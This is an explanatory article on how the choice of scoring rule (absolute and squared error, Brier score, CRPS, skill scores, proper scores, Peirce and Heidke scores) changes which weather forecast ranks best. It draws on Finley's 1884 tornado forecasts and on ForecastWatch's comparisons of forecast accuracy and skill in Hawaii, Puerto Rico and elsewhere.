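# How the choice of scoring rule changes which weather forecast is best

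## How weather forecasts are scored

A weather forecast is a statement about the weather at a given place and a later time. It may give a temperature, an amount of rain, a yes or no answer, or a probability. Meteorologists later compare the forecast with an observation, such as a thermometer or rain gauge reading, and call this forecast verification. A score, or scoring rule, is the formula that turns a forecast and its observation into a number. When people call one forecast better than another, they usually mean that its average score over many days is better.

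There are many scoring rules, and they can rank the same forecasting methods differently. Some measure how close the forecasts came to the actual weather. Others measure how much the forecasts improved on a simple guess, such as "same as yesterday", or how much money they saved the people who used them. The choice of rule matters most where the weather changes little from day to day, as in much of the tropics. Forecasts there are almost always accurate, but so is the simple guess, which makes it hard to improve on.

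People have disagreed about how to score forecasts for about as long as forecasting has been routine. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described a dilemma for forecasters at the US Weather Bureau. They could either ignore the scoring system or let it determine their forecasts, by "hedging" or "playing the system". Many found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to work out what the weather would be.

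### Persistence and climatology

According to *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), a publication of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the usual way to judge a forecast is to compare it with a standard. Meteorologists call this standard the reference forecast and generally use one of two very old methods to produce it.

Persistence is the forecast that tomorrow's weather will equal today's. If the afternoon reached 24 °C, persistence gives 24 °C for tomorrow. Climatology is the forecast taken from past records for that place and time of year, either as an average or as a set of probabilities. If it rained on 30 of the last 100 Fourths of July, climatology gives a 30% chance of rain on the next one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a climatological forecast is the same whether someone issues it a day or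 a month ahead. Its probabilities match the long-run frequencies by construction, but it often lacks sharpness, meaning that it spreads probability more widely than a good forecaster would need to.

Neither method takes any understanding of the atmosphere, which is why they make useful yardsticks. They can also be very hard to beat.

### The basic scores

The online guide *Forecast verification*, which meteorologists maintain, has a sample of ten daily temperature forecasts, few enough to work through by hand. The last row of the table adds persistence forecasts, assuming the days are consecutive.

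| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (°C) | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Observation (°C) | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Persistence (°C) | – | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between forecast and observation. Here the differences are 6, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 1 degrees, which add up to 28, so the mean absolute error is 2.8 °C. The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences. The squares add up to 100, so the mean squared error is 10 square degrees. People often quote its square root, here 3.2 °C, which is in ordinary degrees. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so the 6-degree miss on day 1 accounts for about a fifth of the total absolute error but more than a third of the total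 squared error.

A simpler measure, which the public finds easy to grasp, is the share of forecasts within a tolerance. Five of the ten forecasts came within 2 °C, so the share is 50%. This measure ignores how far the other forecasts missed, so a miss of 3 degrees counts the same as a miss of 30.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts for a yes-or-no event. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not. In Brier's own example of ten actual forecasts, rain fell on three occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.49 on each wet occasion and 0.09 on each dry one, an average of 0.21. The actual forecasts averaged about 0.095. Brier's paper gives these averages as 0.42 and 0.19, twice their values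 on today's scale, because he added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain" together.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, goes further and scores a whole forecast distribution for a quantity. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to no rain, 0.3 to 10 mm and 0.1 to 40 mm, and then 10 mm falls. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give a form of the CRPS that suits hand calculation:

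1. Take the average distance between the values in the forecast and the observation. That is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 9 mm.
2. Take the average distance between two values drawn independently from the forecast. That is 2 × (0.6 × 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 30) = 10.2 mm.
3. Subtract half of the second figure from the first: 9 − 5.1 = 3.9 mm.

When the forecast is a single number, any two draws from it are the same, so step 3 subtracts nothing and the CRPS equals the absolute error. Distributions and single-number forecasts can therefore be compared on the same scale.

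### Skill, and three kinds of goodness

Is a mean absolute error of 2.8 °C good? It depends on the weather. Gneiting and Raftery warn that a comparison of scores from different places or seasons mixes up how well the forecaster did with how predictable the weather was. Meteorologists deal with this by dividing by the error of the reference forecast:

skill score = 1 − (average error score of the forecast ÷ average error score of the reference)

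A perfect forecast gets 1, a forecast no better than the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number.

In the ten-day sample, persistence has no forecast for day 1, so a fair comparison uses only days 2 to 10. On those days, the forecasts have a mean absolute error of 2.4 °C and persistence has 4.6 °C, which gives a skill score of 0.46. With mean squared error, the values are 7.1 and 27.7, and the skill score is 0.74. The same forecasts therefore improve on persistence by 46% or 74%, depending on the error measure. A skill score is hard to interpret without knowing both the error measure and the reference forecast.

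Accuracy and skill both describe how forecasts relate to observations. In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy treated this as only one of three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster thinks. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit, economic or other, that people gain by acting on the forecasts.

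A forecast's quality can differ from its value. The *Forecast verification* guide gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality and almost no value. It also describes a computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. Most standard scores would rate that forecast poorly, but a forecaster writing the public bulletin might find it very useful. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes Murphy as saying that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only through the decisions people make with them.

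To be consistent, a forecast must express the forecaster's uncertainty. A forecaster who has the rain distribution above in mind but tells the public "7 mm" leaves out most of what he or she knows. Murphy called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*. Murphy also thought that this form of inconsistency generally reduced a forecast's quality and value the most.

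### The best single number depends on the score

But newspapers and many users want one number, so the forecaster has to choose which to give. The table shows the expected result of three possible answers, given the same beliefs (0 mm with probability 0.6, 10 mm with 0.3, 40 mm with 0.1).

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Chance of coming within 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
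| 0 mm | **7.0** | 190 | 60% |
| 5 mm | 8.0 | 145 | **90%** |
| 7 mm (the mean) | 8.4 | **141** | 30% |

Each forecast has the best score in one column. The 5 mm forecast does so even though the forecaster is certain that 5 mm will not fall, because it is only 5 mm away from both 0 and 10. All three forecasts are based on the same information about the weather, and only the scoring rule differs.

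The first two columns illustrate a general rule. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean of the distribution, and expected absolute error is lowest when it is the median, the value with half the probability on either side. For squared error, the expected score of any forecast x equals the variance of the distribution plus the square of the distance from x to the mean. The variance here is 141, so the lowest possible expected score is 141, reached only at the mean of 7 mm. A forecast of 0 is 7 mm from the mean, so its expected score is 141 + 49 = 190.

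Raising the forecast from 0 mm to 1 mm increases the absolute error by 1 mm with probability 0.6 and reduces it by 1 mm with probability 0.4, so the average error rises by 0.2 mm. Raising the forecast lowers the average error only while more than half of the probability lies above the forecast. That is never true here, so the best forecast is the median, 0 mm. Daily rainfall is often lopsided in this way, with many dry days and a few very wet ones, so the gap between mean and median is a practical problem for anyone who scores rain forecasts.

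Depending on the scoring rule, a forecaster who always gives the same number can outscore one who knows the process being forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process behind the prices and always reported the true mean for the day. An "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. On relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast, the optimist won.

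The statistician had better information than the other two forecasters throughout. Her problem was that she reported a mean and the evaluator then measured something else. Gneiting added a fourth forecaster who had the same information as the statistician but knew the score in advance and could adapt his forecast to it. He matched or beat the others on every measure. For absolute error, he did this by reporting a value less than half the mean.

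*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) recommends that an evaluator either announce the score in advance or ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean or the median, and then use a score that suits it. Asking only for "a forecast" and picking the error measure later is unfair to forecasters who guessed a different measure, and it can rank the wrong forecaster first.

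### Proper scores

The same problem is sharper for probability forecasts, because forecasters can state their beliefs in full. A score is proper if its expected value is best when forecasters report the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof by Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, takes a few lines of algebra. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and reports p, the expected Brier score is

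q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The reported probability p appears only in the second term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

If the score is the absolute difference between probability and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, where lower is better. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) points out that this score favours reporting 100% whenever the true belief is above one half, and 0% when it is below. The score is therefore improper, and a forecasting office that adopted it would encourage its forecasters to overstate their confidence.

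Bröcker and Smith argue that propriety matters for computer models as well as for human forecasters. Under an improper score, a forecast can have a worse expected score than some rival even when the outcomes follow the forecast's own probabilities. This inconsistency exists whether a person or a model made the forecast. Propriety also matters in practice because developers tune their models to improve the score they have chosen.

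In the rain example, the full distribution also has a better expected CRPS than any single number. The stated distribution's expected score is 5.1 mm, compared with 7.0 mm for the best single number, 0 mm.

However, propriety guarantees only that the correct distribution ranks first in the long run. It does not determine the order of two forecasts that are both wrong. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives an example in which the truth is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one forecast is too wide, and the other is too narrow by the same factor. If that factor is 2, the expected CRPS is 0.66 for the wide forecast and 0.61 for the narrow one, so the narrow forecast ranks higher. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the observed value, has an expected value of 1.74 for the wide forecast and 2.23 for the narrow one, so the wide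 forecast ranks higher. Both scores are strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that such disagreements are unavoidable and persist even with unlimited data. The evaluator therefore has to choose a score that suits how the forecast will be used.

### Why skill against one fixed reference preserves the order

Different error measures can produce different winners. But if everything else stays fixed, the method with the smallest error cannot have a lower skill score than a rival.

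Take two methods, A and B, and score them on the same cases with the same error measure. Call their average errors E_A and E_B, and call the reference's average error on those cases R. Then

skill of A − skill of B = (1 − E_A/R) − (1 − E_B/R) = (E_B − E_A)/R.

R is the same for both methods, and it is positive unless the reference is perfect. When R is positive, A has the higher skill exactly when it has the smaller error, and equal errors give equal skill. Because this holds for every pair, ranking any number of methods by skill gives the same order as ranking them by error, from smallest to largest.

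Suppose a rival of Brier's forecasters had scored 0.125 against their 0.095. With the constant 30% forecast as the reference (0.21), the skill scores are 0.40 for the rival and 0.55 for Brier's forecasters. Against a constant 20% forecast, which would have scored 0.22 on those ten occasions, they become 0.43 and 0.57. Against a much stronger reference, scoring 0.08, both turn negative, at −0.56 and −0.19. Changing the reference moves the zero point and stretches the scale, which can determine whether a method has any skill, but the rival still ranks below Brier's forecasters.

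*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) and *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) also state this result for expected scores. A gap between two methods may still be due to chance. In an economic example from Pohle and colleagues, a new model improved on the old one by 15% at the shortest horizon and by less at longer ones. After they adjusted for the number of horizons compared, the gain was statistically significant only up to three quarters ahead.

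However, Gneiting and Raftery write that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Their point concerns the forecaster's incentives before the weather is known, when the reference score R is still uncertain, so it does not contradict the proof. The problem is most extreme when an evaluator computes a skill score for each day separately and averages the results. Suppose climatology gives a 20% chance of rain. Its Brier score is 0.64 on a wet day and 0.04 on a dry one, so dividing by it makes an error on a dry day count sixteen times as much as the same error on a wet day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% then maximizes expected skill by forecasting about 6%. The expected skill is 0.26 for that forecast and −2.32 for the honest forecast of 50%.

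The formula above averages the errors first and divides once, which removes nearly all of the temptation to hedge. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Once the observations are in, ranking forecasts by skill gives the same order as ranking them by error, however small the sample.

### What can change the order

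A ranking can reverse only if one of the proof's assumptions fails. The simplest case is a change in the error measure, as in the rain table, where the best forecast under absolute error differs from the best under squared error.

The references can also differ. Suppose that forecasts for one town have an average error of 1.0 °C where persistence has 1.2 °C, and forecasts for another town have 3.0 °C where persistence has 6.0 °C. The first town's forecasts are more accurate, but the second town's are more skilful, with a skill score of 0.50 against 0.17. The proof does not apply here because there is no single R. The same problem affects an average of skill scores over many towns. Each town's error is divided by that town's own reference error before averaging, so errors count for more where the reference is already good. Average skill can therefore rank two methods differently from average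 error, even when both methods forecast for exactly the same towns.

A score can also depend on the local climate. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, show that multiplying a score by a constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the observation, does not change which forecast is best. But equitable scores, which give every constant forecast the same expected result under the local climate, use that climate to set the penalties for different kinds of error, so the same beliefs about tomorrow's rain can call for different forecasts in a dry place and a wet one. The Peirce score (the share of events that were forecast minus the share of non-events wrongly forecast as events) is equitable. Using such a score in a different climate is therefore another change of error measure, but it is easy to overlook because the score keeps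 the same name.

Which forecast is best also depends on the user's costs. Suppose that frost strikes on 20 of 100 nights. Service A warns on 18 of the frosty nights and gives 20 false alarms. Service B warns on 12 of them and gives 4 false alarms. A grower pays 1 unit for protection on every night with a warning. If each frost without a warning costs the grower 10 units, following A costs 38 + 20 = 58 units and following B costs 16 + 80 = 96, so A is better. For a grower with a cheaper crop, who loses only 2 units per unprotected frost, A costs 38 + 4 = 42 units and B costs 16 + 16 = 32, so B is better. Meteorologists therefore usually plot a forecast's value against the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents.

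## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884

The argument over how to score a yes-or-no forecast goes back to 1884, when Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. According to NOAA's *Finley's Rules*, the Corps had put him in charge of investigating tornadoes in 1882, and he drew up fifteen forecasting rules during an outbreak in February 1884. For example, he looked for a well-defined area of low pressure that moved slowly enough for heat and moisture to flow north into its southeastern part.

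From March to May, Finley studied the weather map twice a day and stated for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how Finley checked his forecasts. He counted "favourable" as right if at least one funnel cloud clearly crossed the district within the forecast period, usually eight hours, and "unfavourable" as right if none did. He had over 800 reporting stations but thought they were too few to cover the districts properly.

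The table pools all his forecasts. Each case is one district in one forecast period.

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley correctly forecast a tornado 28 times and no tornado 2,680 times, so he was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%. He published the percentage for each month, and most were above 95%.

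Two months later, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that anyone could do better by never forecasting a tornado. That forecast would have been right 2,752 times (98.2%). Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the objection. Gilbert thought the experiment showed "encouraging progress", but that Finley was wrong to pool forecasts of a rare event with forecasts of a common one as if both were equally difficult. A letter to *Science* in August, signed only "G.", had already remarked that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could score 95%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G. was Gilbert.

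Finley made 95 errors and "never" would have made 51, so with "never" as the reference forecast, his skill score is 1 − 95/51 = −0.86. Each hit removes an error that "never" would have made, and each false alarm adds one. So Finley could beat "never" only if more than half of his tornado forecasts came true, and only 28 out of 100 did. He beat it in one batch, the eight-hour forecasts for May, when 8 of his 10 tornado forecasts came true and he was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 97.5% for "never".

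### Gilbert, Peirce and Heidke

Gilbert's first replacement, the ratio of verification, leaves out the correct negatives. It divides the hits by all the cases in which someone either forecast or observed a tornado:

28 ÷ (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228.

The "never" forecast has no hits, so it scores 0. Later meteorologists reinvented this measure at least twice, and it is now better known as the threat score or the critical success index. Gilbert was dissatisfied with it because the same skill gives a higher ratio when the event is common. With "no tornado" as the event, Finley's ratio is 2,680 ÷ (2,680 + 72 + 23) = 0.966.

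His second measure, the ratio of success, also removes the hits that a forecaster would get by luck:

1. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he could have expected 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.82 hits.
2. He had 28 hits, about fifteen times as many, so 26.18 of them were beyond luck.
3. Subtracting the lucky hits from both parts of the first ratio gives 26.18 ÷ (123 − 1.82) = 0.216.

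The result is the same whether the event is "tornado" or "no tornado".

In November 1884, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a different way to allow for luck. Imagine that an infallible forecaster handled a share *i* of the cases, and that an ignorant one handled the rest and forecast tornadoes at random, in a share *j* of them. Only the ignorant forecaster raises false alarms, so (1 − *i*)*j* must equal the share of tornado-free cases with a false alarm, 72/2,752 = 0.026. Both forecasters contribute hits, so *i* + (1 − *i*)*j* must equal the share of tornadoes that were forecast, 28/51 = 0.549. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

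*i* = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

Finley's forecasts have a Peirce score of 0.52, which means his table looks as if an infallible forecaster had handled 52% of the cases and someone who guessed "tornado" about one time in twenty had handled the rest.

The mathematician Myrick Doolittle applied Gilbert's idea to percent correct in 1888. Random forecasts with Finley's totals would have produced 1.82 hits and 2,653.82 correct negatives, or 2,655.64 correct forecasts. Finley had 52.36 more, and a perfect forecaster would have had 147.36 more. The ratio of these two gains, 52.36 ÷ 147.36 = 0.355, is a skill score with random forecasts as the reference. It is now called the Heidke score, after the meteorologist who proposed it again in 1926.

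| Score | Finley | Never forecast a tornado | Always forecast a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Ratio of verification | 0.228 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Ratio of success | 0.216 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce score | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |
| Heidke score | 0.355 | 0 | 0 |

"Always" has 51 hits, but luck accounts for all of them, so it gets 0 on the last three scores.

### Why the corrected scores differ

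The last three scores allow for guessing and still give Finley anything from 0.216 to 0.523. The difference does not come from how much success they credit him with. All three can be written with the same number on top, the 26.18 hits beyond luck. (The Heidke calculation starts from 52.36, exactly twice as much, because with fixed totals every extra hit also brings an extra correct negative.) What differs is the number underneath:

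- For the ratio of success, it is 26.18 plus all 95 errors, or 121.18.
- For the Heidke score, it is 26.18 plus half of the errors, or 73.68.
- For the Peirce score, it is the number of hits beyond luck that a perfect forecaster would have had. A perfect forecaster would have hit all 51 tornadoes, 0.93 of them by luck, which leaves 50.07.

The ratio of success and the Heidke score always rank forecasters in the same order, because if the ratio of success is G, the Heidke score is 2G/(1 + G), which rises whenever G rises. The values 0.216 and 0.355 therefore differ only because the two scores use different scales.

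The Peirce score can rank the forecasts differently because it divides misses by the number of tornadoes, but divides false alarms by the much larger number of tornado-free cases. In Finley's data, one miss lowers the score as much as 54 false alarms.

### When it pays to forecast a tornado

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a tornado in a district is p. A forecast of a tornado will be right with probability p, and a forecast of no tornado with probability 1 − p. If forecasts are scored by percent correct, forecasting a tornado gives a better expected score only if p is above 50%.

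Under the Peirce score, a hit adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts 1/2,752. It pays to forecast a tornado if

p/51 > (1 − p)/2,752,

which means p > 51/2,803, or 1.8%. This is the base rate, the share of all cases in which a tornado occurred. Taggart and Loveday give a more general version. If a miss costs α and a false alarm costs 1 − α, the best forecast is "yes" whenever the probability exceeds 1 − α. Equal costs give the 50% threshold. Setting α to the climatological chance of no tornado, here 98.2%, gives the Peirce threshold, and it is also the only setting that makes such a score equitable.

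The Heidke threshold lies between the two and depends on how good the forecaster already is. Let s be the base rate, w the share of cases with a tornado forecast and h the share with a hit. The Heidke score is then

H = 2(h − sw) ÷ (s + w − 2sw).

One more tornado forecast with probability p adds to the top in proportion to 2(p − s) and to the bottom in proportion to 1 − 2s. The score rises if the first amount divided by the second is greater than H, which means

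p > s + H(½ − s).

A forecaster with no skill should use the base rate as the threshold, and a nearly perfect one should use almost 50%. For Finley's record, the threshold is about 19%. The same threshold applies to the ratio of success, because the two scores rise and fall together.

A tornado occurred 28% of the time when Finley forecast one and 0.9% of the time when he forecast none. Someone who knew only his forecasts would get the best Peirce or Heidke score by repeating them unchanged, but the best percent correct by always forecasting no tornado.

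Suppose a colleague copies Finley's forecasts but also forecasts tornadoes in 100 further cases, each with a 5% chance of a tornado, and tornadoes occur in 5 of them. The colleague has 33 hits, 167 false alarms and 18 misses.

| Forecaster | Percent correct | Heidke score | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never forecasts a tornado | **98.2%** | 0 | 0 |
| Finley | 96.6% | **0.355** | 0.523 |
| Colleague with 100 extra tornado forecasts | 93.4% | 0.241 | **0.586** |

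Kubo (2019), in *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?*, proves that any well-calibrated probability forecasts reach their highest Peirce score when the threshold for forecasting an event is the base rate. He compared this with published results for ten models that forecast solar flares. For the six models with fairly good calibration, the best threshold was within 5 percentage points of the base rate. For the four with poor calibration, it was 15 to 39 points away. A best threshold near the base rate doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, however, because a badly calibrated model can also have its best threshold there. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) still uses this rule, in a method that forecasts an event whenever its estimated probability exceeds the event's average frequency.

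Avalanche forecasters face the same choice. One common method finds past days with similar snow and weather and forecasts an avalanche if at least k of those days had one. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, looked at earlier results for this method in Switzerland and Scotland. The Peirce score was highest at k = 2 for Switzerland and k = 3 for Scotland, while the Heidke score was highest at k = 3 for Switzerland and k = 5 for Scotland. In the Swiss data, no more than 30% of the avalanche forecasts came true at any k, so never forecasting an avalanche would have scored the highest percent correct.

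### The later debate

Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only one in the literature that suits rare and severe events. They want a score to allow for luck, to count misses as worse than false alarms, and to judge the forecasts against the weather rather than the other way round.

The last requirement goes back to a dispute in the 1880s. In 1885, Doolittle first proposed multiplying the Peirce score by the difference between how often tornadoes followed forecasts of a tornado and how often they followed forecasts of none. For Finley, that difference is 28/100 − 23/2,703 = 0.271, and the product is 0.142. Henry Farquhar objected that Doolittle had mixed up two questions, whether the events had been forecast and whether the forecasts had come true. Doolittle replied that Peirce had imagined an omniscient forecaster, and that one could equally imagine an omnipotent djinn who made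 the weather fit the forecasts. Ebert and Milne side with Peirce, since real forecasters have no influence on the weather. That is a good reason for judging forecasters this way, but people who hear a tornado warning mostly want to know how likely it is to come true, which the Peirce score does not measure.

The Peirce score also penalizes false alarms very lightly when events are rare. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page on an Australian verification site, notes that the score in such cases is close to the share of events that were forecast. If Finley had raised twice as many false alarms, 144 instead of 72, his score would have fallen only from 0.523 to 0.497. Ebert and Milne accept that the score encourages forecasters to predict too many events, and regard this as a consequence of penalizing misses heavily.

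But the ratio of 54 to 1 comes from how rare tornadoes are, not from the damage they do. An equally rare but harmless event would get the same ratio, and for a severe event that happened on most days, false alarms would be penalized more heavily than misses. Ebert and Milne concede that this would be a liability for common severe events. Nichols had already argued in 1890, in a passage that Murphy quotes, that whether a warning is wise depends on the "relative importance" of the event as well as its likelihood. A threshold of 1.8% suits someone who loses 54 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm, but not most other people.

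By the same reasoning, percent correct is the right score for someone who loses equally from both errors. That person's loss is proportional to the number of errors, 95 with Finley's forecasts and 51 with "never", so he or she is better off ignoring Finley. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) includes the share of wrong forecasts among its examples of proper scores. If an evaluator counts every probability above 50% as a "yes", a forecaster can never expect to gain by misreporting. The score is not strictly proper, however, because there is no penalty for exaggerating from 60% to 90%. Gilbert's objection shows that percent correct is a poor measure of skill at forecasting tornadoes, but not that it is useless. Ebert and Milne would keep it as a tie-breaker between forecasts with equal Peirce scores.

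All these scores depend on what counts as a hit. For Finley's forecasts of June 1885, a critic named Curtis calculated a verification ratio of 0.21. The ratio rose to 0.40 when he merged neighbouring districts, so that a tornado just across a boundary no longer made a forecast wrong. Another critic, Hazen, weighted tornadoes by their distance from the centre of the district and got 49%.

Scoring gets harder when there are more than two outcomes. A forecast of rain, snow or dry weather can be wrong in six ways, and someone has to decide how bad each one is. Peirce wrote that he had a solution for such cases but did not give it in his paper. Doolittle doubted that there was one, and wrote that "no single numerical expression" could properly solve the problem. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen thought that even a yes-or-no forecast needed more than one number, and preferred to print what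 had followed each kind of forecast. Murphy's view a century later was close to Doolittle's. By then researchers had proposed many scores for three or more outcomes, but all relied on simplifying assumptions, restrictive conditions or arbitrary weights.

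## Temperature in Hawaii and Puerto Rico: high accuracy, low skill

Comparing forecasts for different places is harder than comparing different forecasts of the same weather, as Finley's critics did, because the weather differs too. ForecastWatch, a company that collects forecasts from weather services and checks them against observations, regularly ranks places by how predictable their weather is. Its *Best Places to Live or Work in the United States 2024 Edition* (2024) ranked Hawaii and Puerto Rico first, with an average accuracy of over 75%, and parts of the Upper Midwest and Alaska last, with less than 55%.

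The order is very different when the company ranks places by how much forecasts improve on persistence. According to ForecastWatch's *Best Forecast Skill in the World*, the tropics had the lowest skill in 2022, and Jamestown, a small city in western New York, had the highest in the world. The article adds that forecasts are "still better overall in the tropics".

### What the accuracy figures measure

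ForecastWatch counts a forecast high or low temperature as correct if it is within 3 °F (about 1.7 °C) of the observation. Its "overall average accuracy" includes rain and snow as well as temperature, and averages the results for the forecasts with those for persistence, according to ForecastWatch's *Top Ten Places to Live in the U.S*.

This figure measures how predictable a place is rather than how good its forecasts are. Suppose forecasts are right 80% of the time in one town and 75% in another, while persistence is right 40% of the time in the first and 55% in the second. The first town has more accurate forecasts, but the second has the higher overall figure, 65% against 60%.

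The choice of weather variables may also affect the rankings. In 2005, ForecastWatch ranked US cities on temperature alone. Honolulu came first, and 19 of the top 20 cities were in Hawaii, Florida or California. In 2021 its parent company, Intellovations, published a ranking that also covered rain. Phoenix came first, and no Hawaiian city made the top 20. Sitka in Alaska gets about 3 metres of rain a year but came 18th, because rain there is so frequent that persistence forecasts it correctly almost 75% of the time. Rain can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2024 ranking also covered it and Hawaii was back at the top.

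The company sells forecast data and verification services and advertises them alongside the rankings in ForecastWatch's *Best Places Reports*. It therefore has an interest in persuading people that forecasts need checking, but no obvious reason to favour Hawaii over Minnesota.

### Two stations compared

Ceiba, on the east coast of Puerto Rico, is an extreme case. ForecastWatch's *Forecast High Temperature Accuracy in the United States* reports that 97.1% of forecasts of Ceiba's daily high, made one to three days ahead, were within 3 °F. The figure for persistence, which repeats the latest high, was 94%. At a US location with much more changeable weather, the company's consumer website, ForecastAdvisor, puts the National Weather Service within 3 °F for 76.1% of highs and persistence for only 28.4%. Persistence in Ceiba was therefore right more often than the National Weather Service was at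 the other location.

How much the forecasts improved on persistence depends on how one measures improvement:

| Daily high temperature | Ceiba | Changeable location |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts within 3 °F | 97.1% | 76.1% |
| Persistence within 3 °F | 94% | 28.4% |
| Gain in percentage points | 3.1 | 47.7 |
| Skill score, counting misses | 52% | 67% |
| Skill score, mean squared error (estimate) | 26% | 90% |

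The fourth row counts every forecast outside the 3 °F limit as one error. Ceiba's forecasts missed 2.9% of the time, about half as often as persistence, which missed 6%. For the last row, if the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the standard deviation is 1.6 °F for persistence (94% within 3 °F) and 1.4 °F for Ceiba's forecasts (97.1%). The comparison is rough, partly because the Ceiba figure pools several weather services and the persistence figure covers only one.

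The changeable location does better on all three measures of improvement, but by very different margins. Measuring the gain in percentage points puts the tropics at a particular disadvantage, because where persistence is right 94% of the time, even a perfect forecaster can gain only 6 points. A skill score would give a perfect forecaster 100% in either place.

ForecastWatch's *Where Weather Forecasts Are Easier and Harder to Predict* compares US locations by the simple difference between forecasts and persistence. The company's definition of "skill" is less clear. Its *Europe Best Places to Live Report* describes the area around Belgium as the only one on the continent where forecasts got over 40% more temperatures and precipitation right than persistence did. That 40% could be percentage points or a proportion. If it is percentage points, part of the tropics' low ranking follows from the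 arithmetic.

### Why the tropics are different

ForecastWatch's *Best Places to Live in the World* attributes the pattern mainly to sunlight. The sun is high all year near the equator, so the weather stays fairly consistent. Farther away, cold polar air meets warmer air and produces storms, which change the weather and are harder to forecast. The nearby ocean also steadies the temperature, because water takes a lot of heat to warm up.

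The strip with the highest skill in 2022 ran from near St. Louis northeast to Quebec and New Brunswick. Skill was high there because the weather changes a lot from day to day and forecasters can often predict the changes. Seven of the ten US locations with the least accurate forecasts of high temperature were in Alaska, where weather stations are sparse. A low skill score can therefore mean either that persistence is already very good or that the forecasts are poor.

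The average change in temperature from one day to the next is also the mean absolute error of a one-day persistence forecast. In Honolulu in 2024, it was 1.2 °F for highs and 2.0 °F for lows (ForecastAdvisor, *Weather Forecast Accuracy Last Month (May)*). In Queens, New York City, it was 4.7 °F for highs and 5.1 °F for lows (ForecastAdvisor, *Weather Forecast Accuracy Last Month (November)*). San Juan, Puerto Rico, was in between, at 2.1 °F for highs and 4.1 °F for lows (ForecastAdvisor, *Weather Forecast Accuracy Last Month (November)*). San Juan's lows changed nearly as much as those in Queens, so not all tropical temperatures are steady from day to day.

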